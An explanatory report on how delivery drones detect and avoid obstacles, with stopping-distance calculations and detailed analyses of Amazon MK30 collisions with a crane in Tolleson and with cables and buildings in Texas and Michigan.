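# Obstacle Avoidance in Delivery Drones: How It Works, How It Fails and How It Is Assured

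## How a delivery drone finds its way and avoids obstacles

A delivery drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies itself to a customer with a parcel while a person at a remote station supervises one or more aircraft. It flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning no pilot can see it with their own eyes. Three large operators in the United States are Amazon (Prime Air); Wing, a sister company of Google; and Zipline, which made its first delivery to a Rwandan hospital in 2016. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, reported that in August 2026 Prime Air had 11 American sites, made thousands of deliveries a day and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Wing reports in *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* that it has made well over one million deliveries to date.

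The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps delivery drones below 400 ft above ground level (AGL), measured from the ground directly beneath them. They typically cruise at about 150 to 375 ft, according to the FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026). Flying at these heights prevents many collisions because it keeps drones above houses and most trees and below most crewed aircraft. Drones can still hit cranes, masts and tall buildings, and cruising height gives no protection while a drone climbs out of its depot or descends into a customer's garden.

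Engineers divide the remaining problem into obstacle avoidance and detect-and-avoid. Obstacle avoidance means keeping clear of things on or near the ground, such as buildings, cranes, cables, trees and people. Detect-and-avoid, which the proposed American rule Part 108 covers, means keeping clear of other aircraft.

### One delivery, from launch to landing

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, is an electric aircraft with six propellers and two staggered wings. The FAA's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Tolleson, Arizona* (2024) lists its weight as 78 lb empty and at most 83.2 lb (37.8 kg) with a parcel of up to 5 lb. It rises like a helicopter, then flies forward on its wings like an aeroplane. It can reach customers up to 7.5 miles from the depot and has a top cruising speed of 73 mph. The heights, speeds and times below for each phase of its flight are Amazon's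 figures, reproduced in a noise study by the consultancy Environmental Science Associates (ESA), *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025).

The drone leaves a pad four metres square and climbs straight up to 115 ft in about 15 seconds. During this climb, the obstacles are mostly around the depot, such as the fence, the warehouse next door and drones on neighbouring pads. Over the next 40 seconds it tips into forward flight, accelerates to 58.3 knots (30 m/s, or 67 mph) and climbs to its outbound height, usually about 200 ft. The hazards at that height are few but large, and include cranes, radio masts, high-rise blocks and low-flying helicopters.

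Near the customer, the MK30 takes 30 seconds to slow from cruising speed to a standstill while descending to 140 ft, then another 27 seconds to descend vertically to 13 ft. The air it passes through on this vertical descent is the most cluttered part of the trip and may contain branches, the edge of a roof, telephone and power lines, or a clothesline. The drone hovers at 13 ft for about four seconds and drops the parcel through two doors in its belly. Under Prime Air's safety guidance, no person, animal or object may be within 5 m of the delivery point, and the drone aborts if it detects one. The margin is needed partly because a box that falls 13 ft lands at nearly 9 m/s (about 20 mph).

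The drone then climbs vertically to 197 ft, past the same branches and wires, and flies back higher than it came, typically at 345 ft. The outbound and inbound height bands meet only at 279 ft, which keeps drones flying in opposite directions apart. At the depot it slows, descends for 35 seconds and lands on a pad eight metres square. Leaving out the cruise, all this takes a little over four minutes. Cruising to and from a customer at the edge of the range adds almost seven minutes each way.

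Most other delivery drones hover and lower the parcel on a line (FAA, 2025). Wing's aircraft hovers at about 25 ft and uses a winch. Zipline's newer model hovers as high as 300 ft and lowers a small carrier on a tether. Hovering high keeps the aircraft away from trees and wires, but the line and its load still have to pass between them.

### From sensors to motors

To avoid an obstacle such as a branch, a delivery drone repeats a series of computations many times a second and adjusts its propeller speeds based on the results.

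A delivery drone's software takes in images, radio echoes, satellite signals, and the accelerations and rotations of the airframe. From these it computes the state estimate, which gives the drone's position, height, speed and attitude (how far it tilts, and which way). Accelerometers and gyroscopes respond within milliseconds, but their errors accumulate over seconds, while satellite positioning is slower and noisier but does not drift. A program called a filter combines these sources and gives more weight to whichever it expects to be more accurate at that moment.

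The software also keeps a map of the space around the drone, which marks each region as free, occupied or not yet observed. Designers can have the software treat unobserved space as occupied, which is more cautious but makes the drone fly slowly around every corner, or as free, in which case the drone sometimes encounters a wall there.

The planner is the software that computes the path the drone will fly next. Every path it accepts must meet its hard constraints, such as staying inside free space. Its soft constraints are penalties that discourage paths near obstacles without forbidding them. When the surroundings change or the sensors reveal more of them, the planner computes a new path in flight, which is called replanning. Moving obstacles make this harder because a gap that is open now may close before the drone arrives. *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi,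 2026) describes SANDO, an MIT planner that accounts for the possible future movements of hazards when it builds its safe corridor.

The controller turns the chosen path into motor commands and corrects for gusts. Zipline says its aircraft can adjust their position every 20 milliseconds.

If a drone cannot continue normal flight, it falls back on hovering, returning, landing or cutting its motors. Amazon calls its fallback a Safe Contingent Landing, and sudden wind, dust, a cell tower outage, emergency aircraft nearby or several simultaneous failures can trigger it. Amazon's MK30 switches to vertical flight on its planned route and descends slowly while cameras and radar scan for people, vehicles, poles and rough ground. If the spot below is occupied, it looks for another close by. Wing's drones aim for trees or fields. Zipline's drones deploy a parachute and sound an alert.

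The trigger is often a safety monitor, a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and overrides it when a limit is about to be crossed. The MK30 has a separate computer with a similar role. Amazon says it watches the main flight control program and, if it detects an anomaly, can hand control to a backup controller and start the drone's return to the depot.

Remote human monitors add little to navigation or obstacle avoidance. Amazon's flight monitors watch a map that shows each drone's progress with lines and arrows, and Amazon states that they have no live video feed. They cannot see a wire or a crane ahead, so avoiding it is up to the aircraft and whoever planned the route.

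### What each sensor measures and what it misses

Every sensor in common use leaves gaps, which is why drones carry several kinds.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from each direction, in which trained software picks out people, animals, obstacles and aircraft | Distance; most things in darkness, glare or fog; wires thinner than a pixel; objects unlike any in the training images |
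| Stereo pair (two cameras a fixed distance apart) | Distance, from the shift of an object between the two images | Blank walls and other surfaces without texture; wires that run parallel to the line joining the cameras; fine differences in distance far away |
| Lidar | Distance, from the time a laser pulse takes to come back | Wires that fall between beams; glass and very dark surfaces; objects behind fog, rain or dust |
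| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from radio echoes, in darkness and fog as well | Shape and exact direction; weak reflectors such as plastic or dry wood; small objects whose echo the ground drowns out |
| Satellite positioning | The drone's own position, from the travel times of satellite signals | All obstacles; several metres of accuracy, or far more, where signals bounce off tall buildings |
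| Radio broadcasts from other aircraft (a system called ADS-B) | The position and height that another aircraft transmits | Aircraft without a working transmitter; everything on the ground |

Wires are the hardest obstacles for almost all of these sensors to detect. In *A drone program taking flight* (2019), Amazon called wire detection "one of the hardest challenges for low-altitude flights" and said its computer-vision techniques had met it, but its drones have since struck cables. In the image from a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a cable one centimetre thick and 75 m away is about a third of a pixel wide. At that distance, a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart leaves 26 cm gaps between them, so most sweeps miss the cable.

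The distance error in stereo vision grows with the square of the distance, because a faraway object shifts so little between the two images. With cameras 30 cm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the error is about 8 cm at 10 m and nearly 5 m at 75 m. Stereo vision is therefore accurate enough to judge the distance to a trampoline during a slow descent, but poor at judging the distance to a mast at cruising speed.

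Operators combine methods to detect other aircraft. Amazon monitors the signals that "many aircraft" use to broadcast their position, and because some aircraft don't send them, its MK30 drone also searches with cameras. Warwick's *Zipline Develops Detect-And-Avoid System For Delivery Drones* reports that Zipline has built an array of small microphones that can detect aircraft up to 2,000 m away.

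### Surveyed obstacles and new ones

Amazon says its Prime Air planning software generates a detailed model of the operating area before take-off and draws flight paths around the buildings, bridges and power lines in it. The drone's onboard sensors then have to find any other obstacles, such as a child's toy in a garden, or a clothesline or trampoline that satellite images did not capture. To test the drone with moving obstacles, Amazon's staff put a toy on the landing spot and pulled it away on a rope.

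Surveyed obstacles and obstacles detected in flight are subject to different errors. A survey can be thorough and include wires that no onboard camera would pick out in time, but it leaves out anything put up after it was made. Two MK30s struck a mobile crane in Tolleson on 1 October 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane had gone up that morning. A survey also records obstacles at fixed positions on the Earth, so the drone avoids them only if its own position estimate is right. If that estimate is 3 m too far to the left, every surveyed wall and wire is 3 m out of place relative to the drone. This error doesn't affect obstacles that the drone's own camera or radar finds, because the sensor measures their position relative to the aircraft, but the drone may detect them too late to avoid them.

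### How much room a drone needs to stop

How late is too late follows from simple mechanics. Suppose a drone flies at speed *v*, and a time *t* passes between the moment an obstacle comes within the sensors' reach and the moment braking begins. In that time the drone covers a distance *v t*. If it then brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, it needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to come to rest. The stopping distance is therefore

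d = v t + v²/(2a).

A drone that flies at 25 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² (about half the acceleration of gravity) travels 12.5 m before it starts to brake and 62.5 m while braking, or 75 m in all. The table uses the same braking rate with different speeds and reaction times.

| Speed | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.5 s | Reaction 1 s | Reaction 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
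| 5 m/s | 3 m | 5 m | 7.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 11 m | 15 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 42 m | 50 m | 60 m | 80 m |
| 25 m/s | 65 m | 75 m | 87.5 m | 112.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 93 m | 105 m | 120 m | 150 m |

Stopping distance depends mainly on speed. With a half-second reaction time, going from 10 to 20 m/s more than triples the distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At the MK30's cruising speed of 30 m/s, cutting the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds saves only 12 m out of 105. Reaction time also includes more than the planner's computation. The detection software may need several images to confirm that an object is real, and the airframe needs time to respond. If detection takes half a second, even a planner that responds in five milliseconds can't start avoiding an obstacle until that half-second has passed.

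The formula uses speed over the ground, so a 5 m/s tailwind raises a drone's speed from 30 to 35 m/s and its stopping distance from 105 to 140 m. The assumed braking is also optimistic for a winged aircraft. In routine flight the MK30 slows from 30 m/s to rest over 30 seconds, an average deceleration of 1 m/s², which at a steady rate takes 450 m. It would brake harder in an emergency, by an amount that depends on how quickly it can tip from forward flight into a hover.

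A drone can also swerve around an obstacle instead of stopping. Shifting 5 m sideways at the same 5 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds. Including the half-second reaction, a drone flying at 25 m/s covers 48 m during the manoeuvre, against 75 m to stop. This shorter distance is the practical reason for replanning in flight. The advantage disappears if the obstacle is wide, and swerving is safe only if the space beside the obstacle is free. Close to the ground, the drone needs much less room to stop. The MK30 descends into a garden at about 1.4 m/s and, on the same assumptions, could stop in less than a metre.

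### Four ways the chain breaks

A drone may fail to detect an obstacle, perhaps because the obstacle is missing from the survey and too thin, dark or unfamiliar for the sensors. It may also detect the obstacle too late to avoid it. For example, a drone flying at 30 m/s that needs 105 m to stop will hit a wide wall if it first detects the wall at 60 m.

Even when every sensor pointed at the outside world works perfectly, a drone can misjudge its own position or height and plan its path from the wrong place. If its height estimate is too high, the drone descends into the ground, and if the estimate is too low, it may release the parcel from far above the garden. Amazon acknowledged in 2025 that dust could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor on the MK30 and, in extremely rare cases, could have produced an inaccurate height, though it said this had caused no safety events in service.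 It paused all deliveries to fix the problem. Flying's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the pause lasted more than two months and came after reports of crashes in testing.

A planning problem is infeasible when no path meets all the hard constraints, which can happen in a narrow space between a wall and a tree. It is also infeasible when the planner runs out of time before finding a path, which depends on computing power and how crowded the scene is. Late detection can cause either problem, because the drone has fewer possible paths with each metre it flies. At 30 m/s, with the assumptions above, a drone that detects a crane boom at 60 m has just enough room to move 5 m aside, but one that detects it at 55 m does not.

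The fallback manoeuvre can also do harm by itself. Hovering uses up the battery, and returning takes the drone back through air that may contain the same obstacle. An MK30 whose motors are cut at 200 ft would hit the ground at about 35 m/s (close to 80 mph), ignoring air resistance. A parachute is far gentler, but the wind then affects where the aircraft lands. Zipline's 55 lb drones came down by parachute twice over Texas within six weeks, according to DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026). Even in a slow, controlled landing, an 80 lb machine with six turning propellers comes down on a spot that its own cameras and radar have to choose, sometimes just after another onboard system has failed. Safety engineers use the term "ground risk" for the chance that a drone kills or injures someone as it comes down, which depends as much on who is underneath as on the aircraft.

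## Two Amazon drones strike the same crane: Tolleson, Arizona, 2025

At 09:49 on 1 October 2025, an MK30 on a delivery flight hit a construction crane in Tolleson, west of Phoenix. Nine minutes later, a second MK30 hit the same crane. The crane had gone up between two of Amazon's daily checks for new obstacles, so it was missing from the survey, and neither drone's sensors prevented its collision.

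The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened a case on each drone. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* reproduces the agency's narrative of the first collision, and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* reproduces its narrative of the second. The investigators attribute most facts to the crane operator, the first responders, Amazon or the drones' track data, which is useful because these sources sometimes disagree.

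### The morning of 1 October

The crane was a Link-Belt ATC-3275, a 275-ton mobile crane with a 67 ft lattice extension that unfolds from the end of its boom. DroneXL (2025) reported that it was there for work on a business's roof. It stood about 1.25 miles north-east of Amazon's depot.

Amazon told the NTSB that its Ground Surveillance Crews normally scan the surrounding area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane truck was already on site during that morning's scan, but its boom was down, so it was not an obstruction.

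| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's crews scan the area and find no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the depot, heading north |
| 09:48:08 | The first drone turns east |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data end at about 200 ft AGL, about 150 ft west of the crane |
| About 09:49 | The crane operator feels an impact and stops work |
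| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the depot, heading north |
| 09:57:30 | The second drone turns east |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to drop from about 200 ft AGL |
| 09:58:08 | The second drone's data end at about 60 ft AGL, about 160 ft east of the crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next scan is due |

The morning scan was too early to detect the crane, by as little as 32 minutes. When the first drone struck, the crane had been up, unrecorded, for between 1 hour 49 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes, depending on when in that half-hour the workers finished raising it. The operator was still examining the damage when the second drone arrived. Without the collisions, Amazon's crews would probably have first seen the crane at midday, four to four and a half hours after it went up.

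### How high the drones were when they hit

Amazon had planned the route at about 200 ft above the ground. The crane operator put the extended crane's height at about 197.3 ft, a figure precise enough to suggest an instrument reading. The heights are not exact enough to confirm that a drone on the route would have passed less than 3 ft above the crane's tip. The NTSB reports two pairs of heights for the second drone, each giving its height above sea level and above the ground, and the pairs imply ground levels 5 ft apart.

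The crane operator put the impacts lower, at 150 to 165 ft, which is hard to reconcile with the first drone's data. Those data end with the drone at about 200 ft AGL and some 150 ft (46 m) short of the crane, a distance it would cover in a second and a half at its cruising speed of 30 m/s. To hit the boom at 165 ft, it would have had to drop 35 ft in that time, which is close to free fall, and to hit it at 150 ft it would have had to descend faster than free fall.

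The distance to the crane is also uncertain. The NTSB gives the crane's angle as about 25°, presumably from the vertical, since a boom only 25° above the horizontal would have to be 467 ft long to reach 197 ft, and this crane's greatest height is 300.6 ft. A boom leaning 25° from the vertical has its tip roughly 90 ft to one side of its foot. The narratives don't give the direction of the lean, and it is unclear whether they measure distance to the truck or to the boom. The first drone's last recorded position could therefore have been about 60 to 240 ft from the point it hit. At the longer distance it had time to descend, but nothing else suggests that it did. More likely, the operator was judging by eye an impact far overhead and guessed 35 to 50 ft too low. The drones left paint on the crane, but the narratives don't give its position along the boom, which would settle the question.

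The second drone's recorded height fell by 145 ft in four seconds. It was flying east and its last recorded point is east of the crane, so it had passed the boom by then. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* noted that it was unclear whether the descent began before the impact.

The figures fit well with the drone flying level until about a second after 09:58:04, hitting the boom near its tip and then falling freely for three seconds, which is how long an object takes to fall 145 ft. During the fall it would have travelled another 160 ft east at about half its cruising speed, as one might expect after hitting a steel boom.

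If the drone was instead already descending and hit the boom at 150 to 165 ft, as the crane operator's estimate implies, a steady downward acceleration would have brought it to that height about two seconds into the drop. It would then have covered the remaining 160 ft of horizontal distance in two seconds, at about four-fifths of cruising speed, so the collision would barely have slowed it. That seems unlikely, though a boom leaning east would make it more plausible by shortening the distance.

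### Whether either drone reacted to the crane

Neither narrative describes a turn or a climb in the seconds before the collision. Under the braking and reaction times assumed earlier, an MK30 at 30 m/s needs about 105 m to stop and just under 60 m to move 5 m sideways. If the first drone's last recorded position was 46 m from the boom, it should already have been braking hard or starting to turn by then if it had detected the crane in time. The narrative includes no speeds, so the drone may have been braking, but its heading and height were unchanged. This is fairly good evidence that it did not react in time.

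The collisions are much weaker evidence of why the drones failed to avoid the crane. The sensors may have missed the boom or detected it too late. The software may have discarded a faint detection as noise, or it may have located the boom's tip correctly and calculated that the gap above it was wide enough.

The second drone's drop looks like a fall. It averaged 11 m/s, about eight times the speed at which an MK30 descends over a customer's garden and far too fast for a Safe Contingent Landing. Diving also would not have been a sensible way to avoid this crane, because the boom ran down to the truck. Still, a drone that detected the boom in the last second and manoeuvred abruptly could have left much the same record.

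Neither the weather nor the light readily explains the strikes. Just before the first one, the wind was calm, the sky had no cloud ceiling and visibility was 10 miles. By calculation, the sun was about 39° above the horizon in the south-east, roughly 50° from the drones' direction of flight, so it was not shining straight into a forward camera.

A boom is also far easier to see than a wire. In the camera assumed earlier, a boom one metre wide covers about 24 pixels at the 105 m stopping distance. But the top of this boom was harder to see than a solid one. If the workers had unfolded the whole lattice extension, everything above roughly 137 ft was lattice, and both the operator's impact heights and the drones' recorded heights suggest that the drones hit that part. An open lattice is mostly air, so the background shows through it in a camera image and many lidar pulses pass between its bars.

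### Five hours between scans

When a drone's onboard system misses an obstacle, the miss matters most if the survey has missed it too, and Amazon's scans left long gaps. With scans at about 7 a.m. and noon, a crane raised at a random time between them would stand for two and a half hours on average before the next scan. The afternoon gap was longer because Amazon's routine included no scan after midday until the next morning, although the FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) for the Tolleson depot allows for deliveries between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. A crane raised at 12:30 p.m. and lowered at 5 p.m. would not have appeared in any scan.

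More frequent scans shorten the gap but do not close it. Hourly scans from 06:58 would have found the Tolleson crane by 08:58 at the latest, about 50 minutes before the first strike, if the crews could see it. The MK30's 7.5-mile range covers 174 square miles, and the narratives omit how many rooftops the crews used and whether they had binoculars. From 1.25 miles, a boom one metre wide spans 1.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), slightly above the limit of normal eyesight, which is about one arcminute. From 7.5 miles it spans 0.3 arcminutes, too small to see with the naked eye.

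DroneXL asked whether Amazon's route planning takes account of the notices pilots receive about construction, but those notices might not have helped here. American rules generally require builders to notify the FAA of structures taller than 200 ft, and of lower ones only in certain places, such as near an airport. A 197 ft crane could legally go up without appearing in the FAA's records, and Amazon's outbound drones fly at almost exactly that height.

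Flying higher would have avoided this crane. An MK30 returning to the depot at its typical 345 ft would have cleared the tip by almost 150 ft, and would have cleared it even with the crane at its full height of 300.6 ft. But the 400 ft ceiling leaves little room to raise the flight paths of both outbound and inbound drones.

The drones could also keep the survey up to date. If each MK30 reported new obstacles it detected along its route, the gap between surveys would shrink from hours to the time between flights. This would require onboard sensors that can recognise a crane from the air, and the Tolleson collisions give reason to doubt that the MK30's could.

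### Seven minutes to hold the second drone

The second collision required another failure, because the second drone was still at the depot when the first drone's data ended at 09:49:03. It had run its flight checks but did not depart until 09:56:25. Amazon could have prevented the collision by keeping it at the depot during those 7 minutes and 22 seconds, or by turning it back during about the next 99 seconds.

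There is no public account of what Amazon's staff saw or did in that time. Presumably one of the flight monitors could see on the map that the first drone had stopped reporting its position. A drone that stops reporting has not necessarily crashed. Its radio may have failed, or it may have landed safely out of contact, so someone has to decide how long to wait before assuming it has crashed.

The argument for not waiting was strong in this case because the second drone was about to fly past the same spot with the same type of sensors and a survey that also lacked the crane. Unless a defect in the first drone alone had brought it down, the same cause was likely to threaten the second.

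An operator's software could automatically hold all departures after an unexplained loss, or close only the stretch of route around the lost drone's last position, until someone has found out what happened. In Tolleson, closing a circle 100 m in radius would have been enough, since the first drone's last position was within about 75 m of the boom even on the least favourable reading of the NTSB's distances. Either measure would cause a delay after every radio dropout, so an operator that has many dropouts will be tempted to wait longer before closing anything. In Tolleson, the second drone would have left during any wait of more than about seven minutes.

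The crane operator knew about the collision almost at once, but the narratives contain no record of contact between the operator and Amazon before the second strike. The operator had stopped work but had not lowered the boom, and had no reason to expect another drone.

Light traffic may have limited the losses to two drones. The FAA's assessment allows for up to 469 deliveries a day over as many as ten hours, which works out to one departure every 77 seconds. At that rate, about seven drones would have left the depot in the nine minutes between the strikes, though only those on routes past the crane would have been in danger.

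In its comments on the FAA's proposed rule for drones, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025), which represents private pilots, declined to speculate about the cause but wrote that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate that "a systemic problem exists that must be examined and addressed." The argument is good but incomplete. If an MK30 failed to avoid cranes only rarely and at random, two failures in succession would be very unlikely, so the chance of failing to avoid this crane was probably high for any MK30 on that route and at that height. The estimated chance would be lower if other drones had avoided the crane earlier that morning, but the narratives do not give the number of flights that passed it between 08:00 and 09:49.

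### Fires and a two-day pause

The wreckage fell in two parking lots. According to DroneXL, one drone came down near the crane and the other near 96th Avenue. Fire crews from Tolleson and Avondale responded, and Phoenix sent a hazardous-materials team because of the smoke and the damaged lithium-ion batteries. The crane had no structural damage.

Both NTSB narratives describe a battery that was thrown from the drone and caught fire, while an FAA notice quoted in Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix* mentions a fire on only one aircraft. Both agencies recorded no injuries, but a Tolleson police sergeant cited by The Washington Times (2025) said that one person was treated for smoke inhalation at the scene. The falling wreckage hit nobody, though it could have killed someone.

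Amazon paused its Tolleson deliveries after the crashes and resumed them two days later, on Friday 3 October. It had finished an internal review by Thursday. Spokesperson Terrence Clark told Reuters in a statement that the company was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Amazon still added what Clark called "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to watch for moving obstructions such as cranes. He did not say how often they would take place or who would do them. The crane in Tolleson had been up for about two hours and was stationary when the second drone hit it, so "moving" describes it only loosely.

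Amazon's finding could be accurate if the MK30 was never able to detect an open lattice boom reliably at cruising speed and Amazon depended on its ground crews to find such obstacles first. Nothing would have malfunctioned, but the design would leave a drone with no working protection whenever the survey was out of date. That would also be hard to reconcile with Amazon's publicity, which, as AOPA recalled in its coverage, said the MK30 had "a best-in-class perception system to detect and avoid obstacles."

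The extra inspections alone don't show that Amazon thought its onboard system could not cope with real towns, although DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) called them a tacit admission of this. Inspections are the quickest thing to change after a crash, and Amazon may have altered its software later without announcing it. But inspections for cranes do little to prevent collisions with cables and walls, which MK30s have since hit in Waco, Richardson and suburban Detroit.

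The NTSB released its preliminary findings within weeks, and Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) reproduced both narratives on 24 October. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency had opened a Class 3 investigation, which is intended to find the safety issues behind an accident. Fourteen months after the collisions, no final report or finding of probable cause appears to be public, and NTSB Reports lists both cases as "Factual report". Investigators recovered both drones and downloaded their flight data. The published narratives use those data only for times, headings, heights and positions, and do not describe what the cameras or radar detected as the drones approached the boom.

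## Collisions near homes: cables in Waco and Huntington Woods, an apartment wall in Richardson

The Tolleson crane had been up for about two hours when the drones hit it, so an outdated survey partly explains that accident. Within the next 14 months, MK30s also hit two cables and an apartment building, all at or near homes. In each case the drone was held up by its propellers and probably moving slowly, so it should have needed very little room to stop.

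### Waco, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, 13 days after Amazon began delivering in Waco, Texas, one of its MK30 drones hit an overhead internet cable. The drone had dropped a parcel in a customer's backyard at about 12:45 p.m. and was climbing away when the cable caught one of its six propellers. DroneXL (2025), drawing on a video verified by CNBC, reported that the drone cut through the cable, that its motors then shut down, and that it came to rest largely intact with minor propeller damage.

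How the drone got down is slightly unclear. The Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable* reports that it shut down its motor and then lowered itself safely to the ground. A multicopter can't lower itself safely after its motors stop, because it needs the propellers turning to stay up. A 78 lb drone falling 6 m without power would hit the lawn at about 11 m/s (24 mph), which would probably break more than a propeller. Either the drone was much lower than 6 m, or it came down under power and the motors stopped near the ground. The second explanation fits Amazon's statement that the drone made a Safe Contingent Landing.

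The drone's fallback landing in Waco seems to have worked, but only after obstacle avoidance had failed. An Amazon spokesperson said, "This was not a crash," as quoted in The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon's website compares the landing procedure to an airliner diverting when the weather changes. The comparison doesn't suit Waco very well, because an airliner diverts to avoid trouble and this drone landed after hitting a cable.

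Amazon reported the incident to the FAA and said the line carried internet service, not power. In Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, a spokesperson said there were no injuries or "widespread" outages and that Amazon had apologised and paid for the repair. The affected customer presumably had no service until the repair.

The FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB declined to, and a spokesperson told FLYING that the collision was a "non-action event". Federal rules generally define a drone accident as one that kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages a drone with an airworthiness approval. A severed cable on a customer's property doesn't meet that definition. So there is no NTSB narrative for Waco like those that gave times and heights for the Tolleson drones.

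### Richardson, February 2026

On 4 February 2026, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. Cessy Johnson, who lives there, had started filming because she had never seen one of the drones in operation. In her account, reported in AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026), the drone appeared to move slowly towards the building, fragments fell, and the drone crashed below and began to smoke.

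The Richardson Fire Department responded, and officials reported minimal damage and no fire. OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage*, an AI-generated summary, mentions a small grass fire, but the officials' account is better evidence. Amazon apologised "for any inconvenience", said it was investigating the cause, and arranged repairs. The FAA also opened an investigation.

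Amazon said that the drone was in vertical flight. An MK30 flies this way when it descends to a garden, hovers, climbs out or makes a Safe Contingent Landing, so the crash could have happened during any of these. FLYING reported that the crash raised concerns about how well that landing procedure works, but Amazon did not say that the drone had been using it.

Reports from the days after the crash do not establish a cause. The explanations that suit a cable don't carry over to an apartment building, because a wall is large and should have been in the survey. If the drone was moving at 2 m/s, it could have stopped in 1.4 m with a half-second reaction and the braking assumed earlier, so late detection would explain the crash only if the drone detected the wall from less than 1.4 m away. An error in the drone's own position, a wall without enough texture for stereo cameras, a gust or a failing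 motor could each put a slow drone into a wall, and Johnson's description doesn't help distinguish between them.

### Huntington Woods, November 2026

*Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) describes a collision in Huntington Woods, outside Detroit. At around 4:30 p.m. on Friday 20 November 2026, an MK30 dropped shampoo in Jim Brennan's backyard, then struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed. Brennan said the drone lost a propeller. He and his wife, who had ordered the shampoo, had expected a truck until they got a message that a drone would bring it in seven minutes.

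Brennan told the television station WXYZ that he suddenly realised the drone was under a wire and was going to come up into it (quoted in Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). After the impact, he said, the drone struggled to climb "like a sick bird". It came down on the garage of his neighbour, Logan Coomes, and became tangled in power lines.

The order of those last events is in dispute. The FAA's preliminary notice, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), lists the fibre cable first, then the garage, then the power lines. The local electricity company, DTE Energy, said the drone hit the roof after getting tangled in an electric line, according to CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* (2026). If DTE is right, the drone flew into a second set of wires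 before it came down. Amazon's statement to CNBC, reproduced in LampLighter's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes on House* (2026), understates the crash on either account by saying that the drone had "landed on a resident's garage".

Losing a propeller probably explains why this collision ended so much worse than the one in Waco. An empty MK30 weighs about 347 newtons, so in a hover each of its six propellers lifts about 58. If a symmetrical six-propeller aircraft loses one, the flight computer can rebalance it by slowing the opposite propeller. The remaining four must then lift about 87 newtons each, 50% more than before. The aircraft may have that much thrust in reserve, but it also has less control over which way it points. Amazon had tested the MK30 with an engine out in Oregon in 2024. In a collision, unlike in a test of that kind, the cable may still be wrapped around the airframe or may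 have damaged a second propeller.

Coomes said an Amazon team arrived within ten minutes, but the drone stayed on the roof until about 7:30 p.m., three hours after the crash. DTE briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026). Charles (2026), in *Amazon Drone Delivers Shampoo To Home In Michigan, Crashes Into Garage*, adds that neighbours temporarily lost internet service, which is plausible but comes from that account alone. The impact lifted shingles and left a gap in the garage roof that Coomes said would let in rain.

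Amazon said that nobody was hurt and that it investigates whenever a delivery "does not go as planned". It offered to help pay for the damage to Coomes's roof and gave Coomes a $100 gift card. Brennan said that his house is now on a no-drone list. This protects the Brennans' garden, but drones can still deliver next door. Coomes hadn't ordered anything when the drone damaged the roof.

The FAA announced its investigation on Monday 23 November. Two days later the NTSB told Gil that it was gathering information and had not decided whether to open a case. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) describes both agencies as investigating. The NTSB may have opened a case since then, or the magazine may have counted the information-gathering as an investigation.

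Amazon calls such incidents "extremely rare", and per flight they are. The company said in November that Prime Air had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. Richardson and Huntington Woods are two collisions in fewer than a million deliveries, or more than one per 500,000. At Amazon's current volume of nearly 6,000 flights a day, that is at least one every twelve weeks or so. Amazon's goal, according to FLYING, is 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At the same rate, that would produce a thousand such collisions a year, which would be hard to defend even if the current rate is tolerable. Two events are too few to fix the rate precisely, and the drones may improve.

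### Why the climb may be worse than the descent

Both drones hit the cables while climbing. This is weak evidence that the climb is more dangerous than the descent, because if the two were equally dangerous, there would still be a one in four chance that both strikes happened during the climb.

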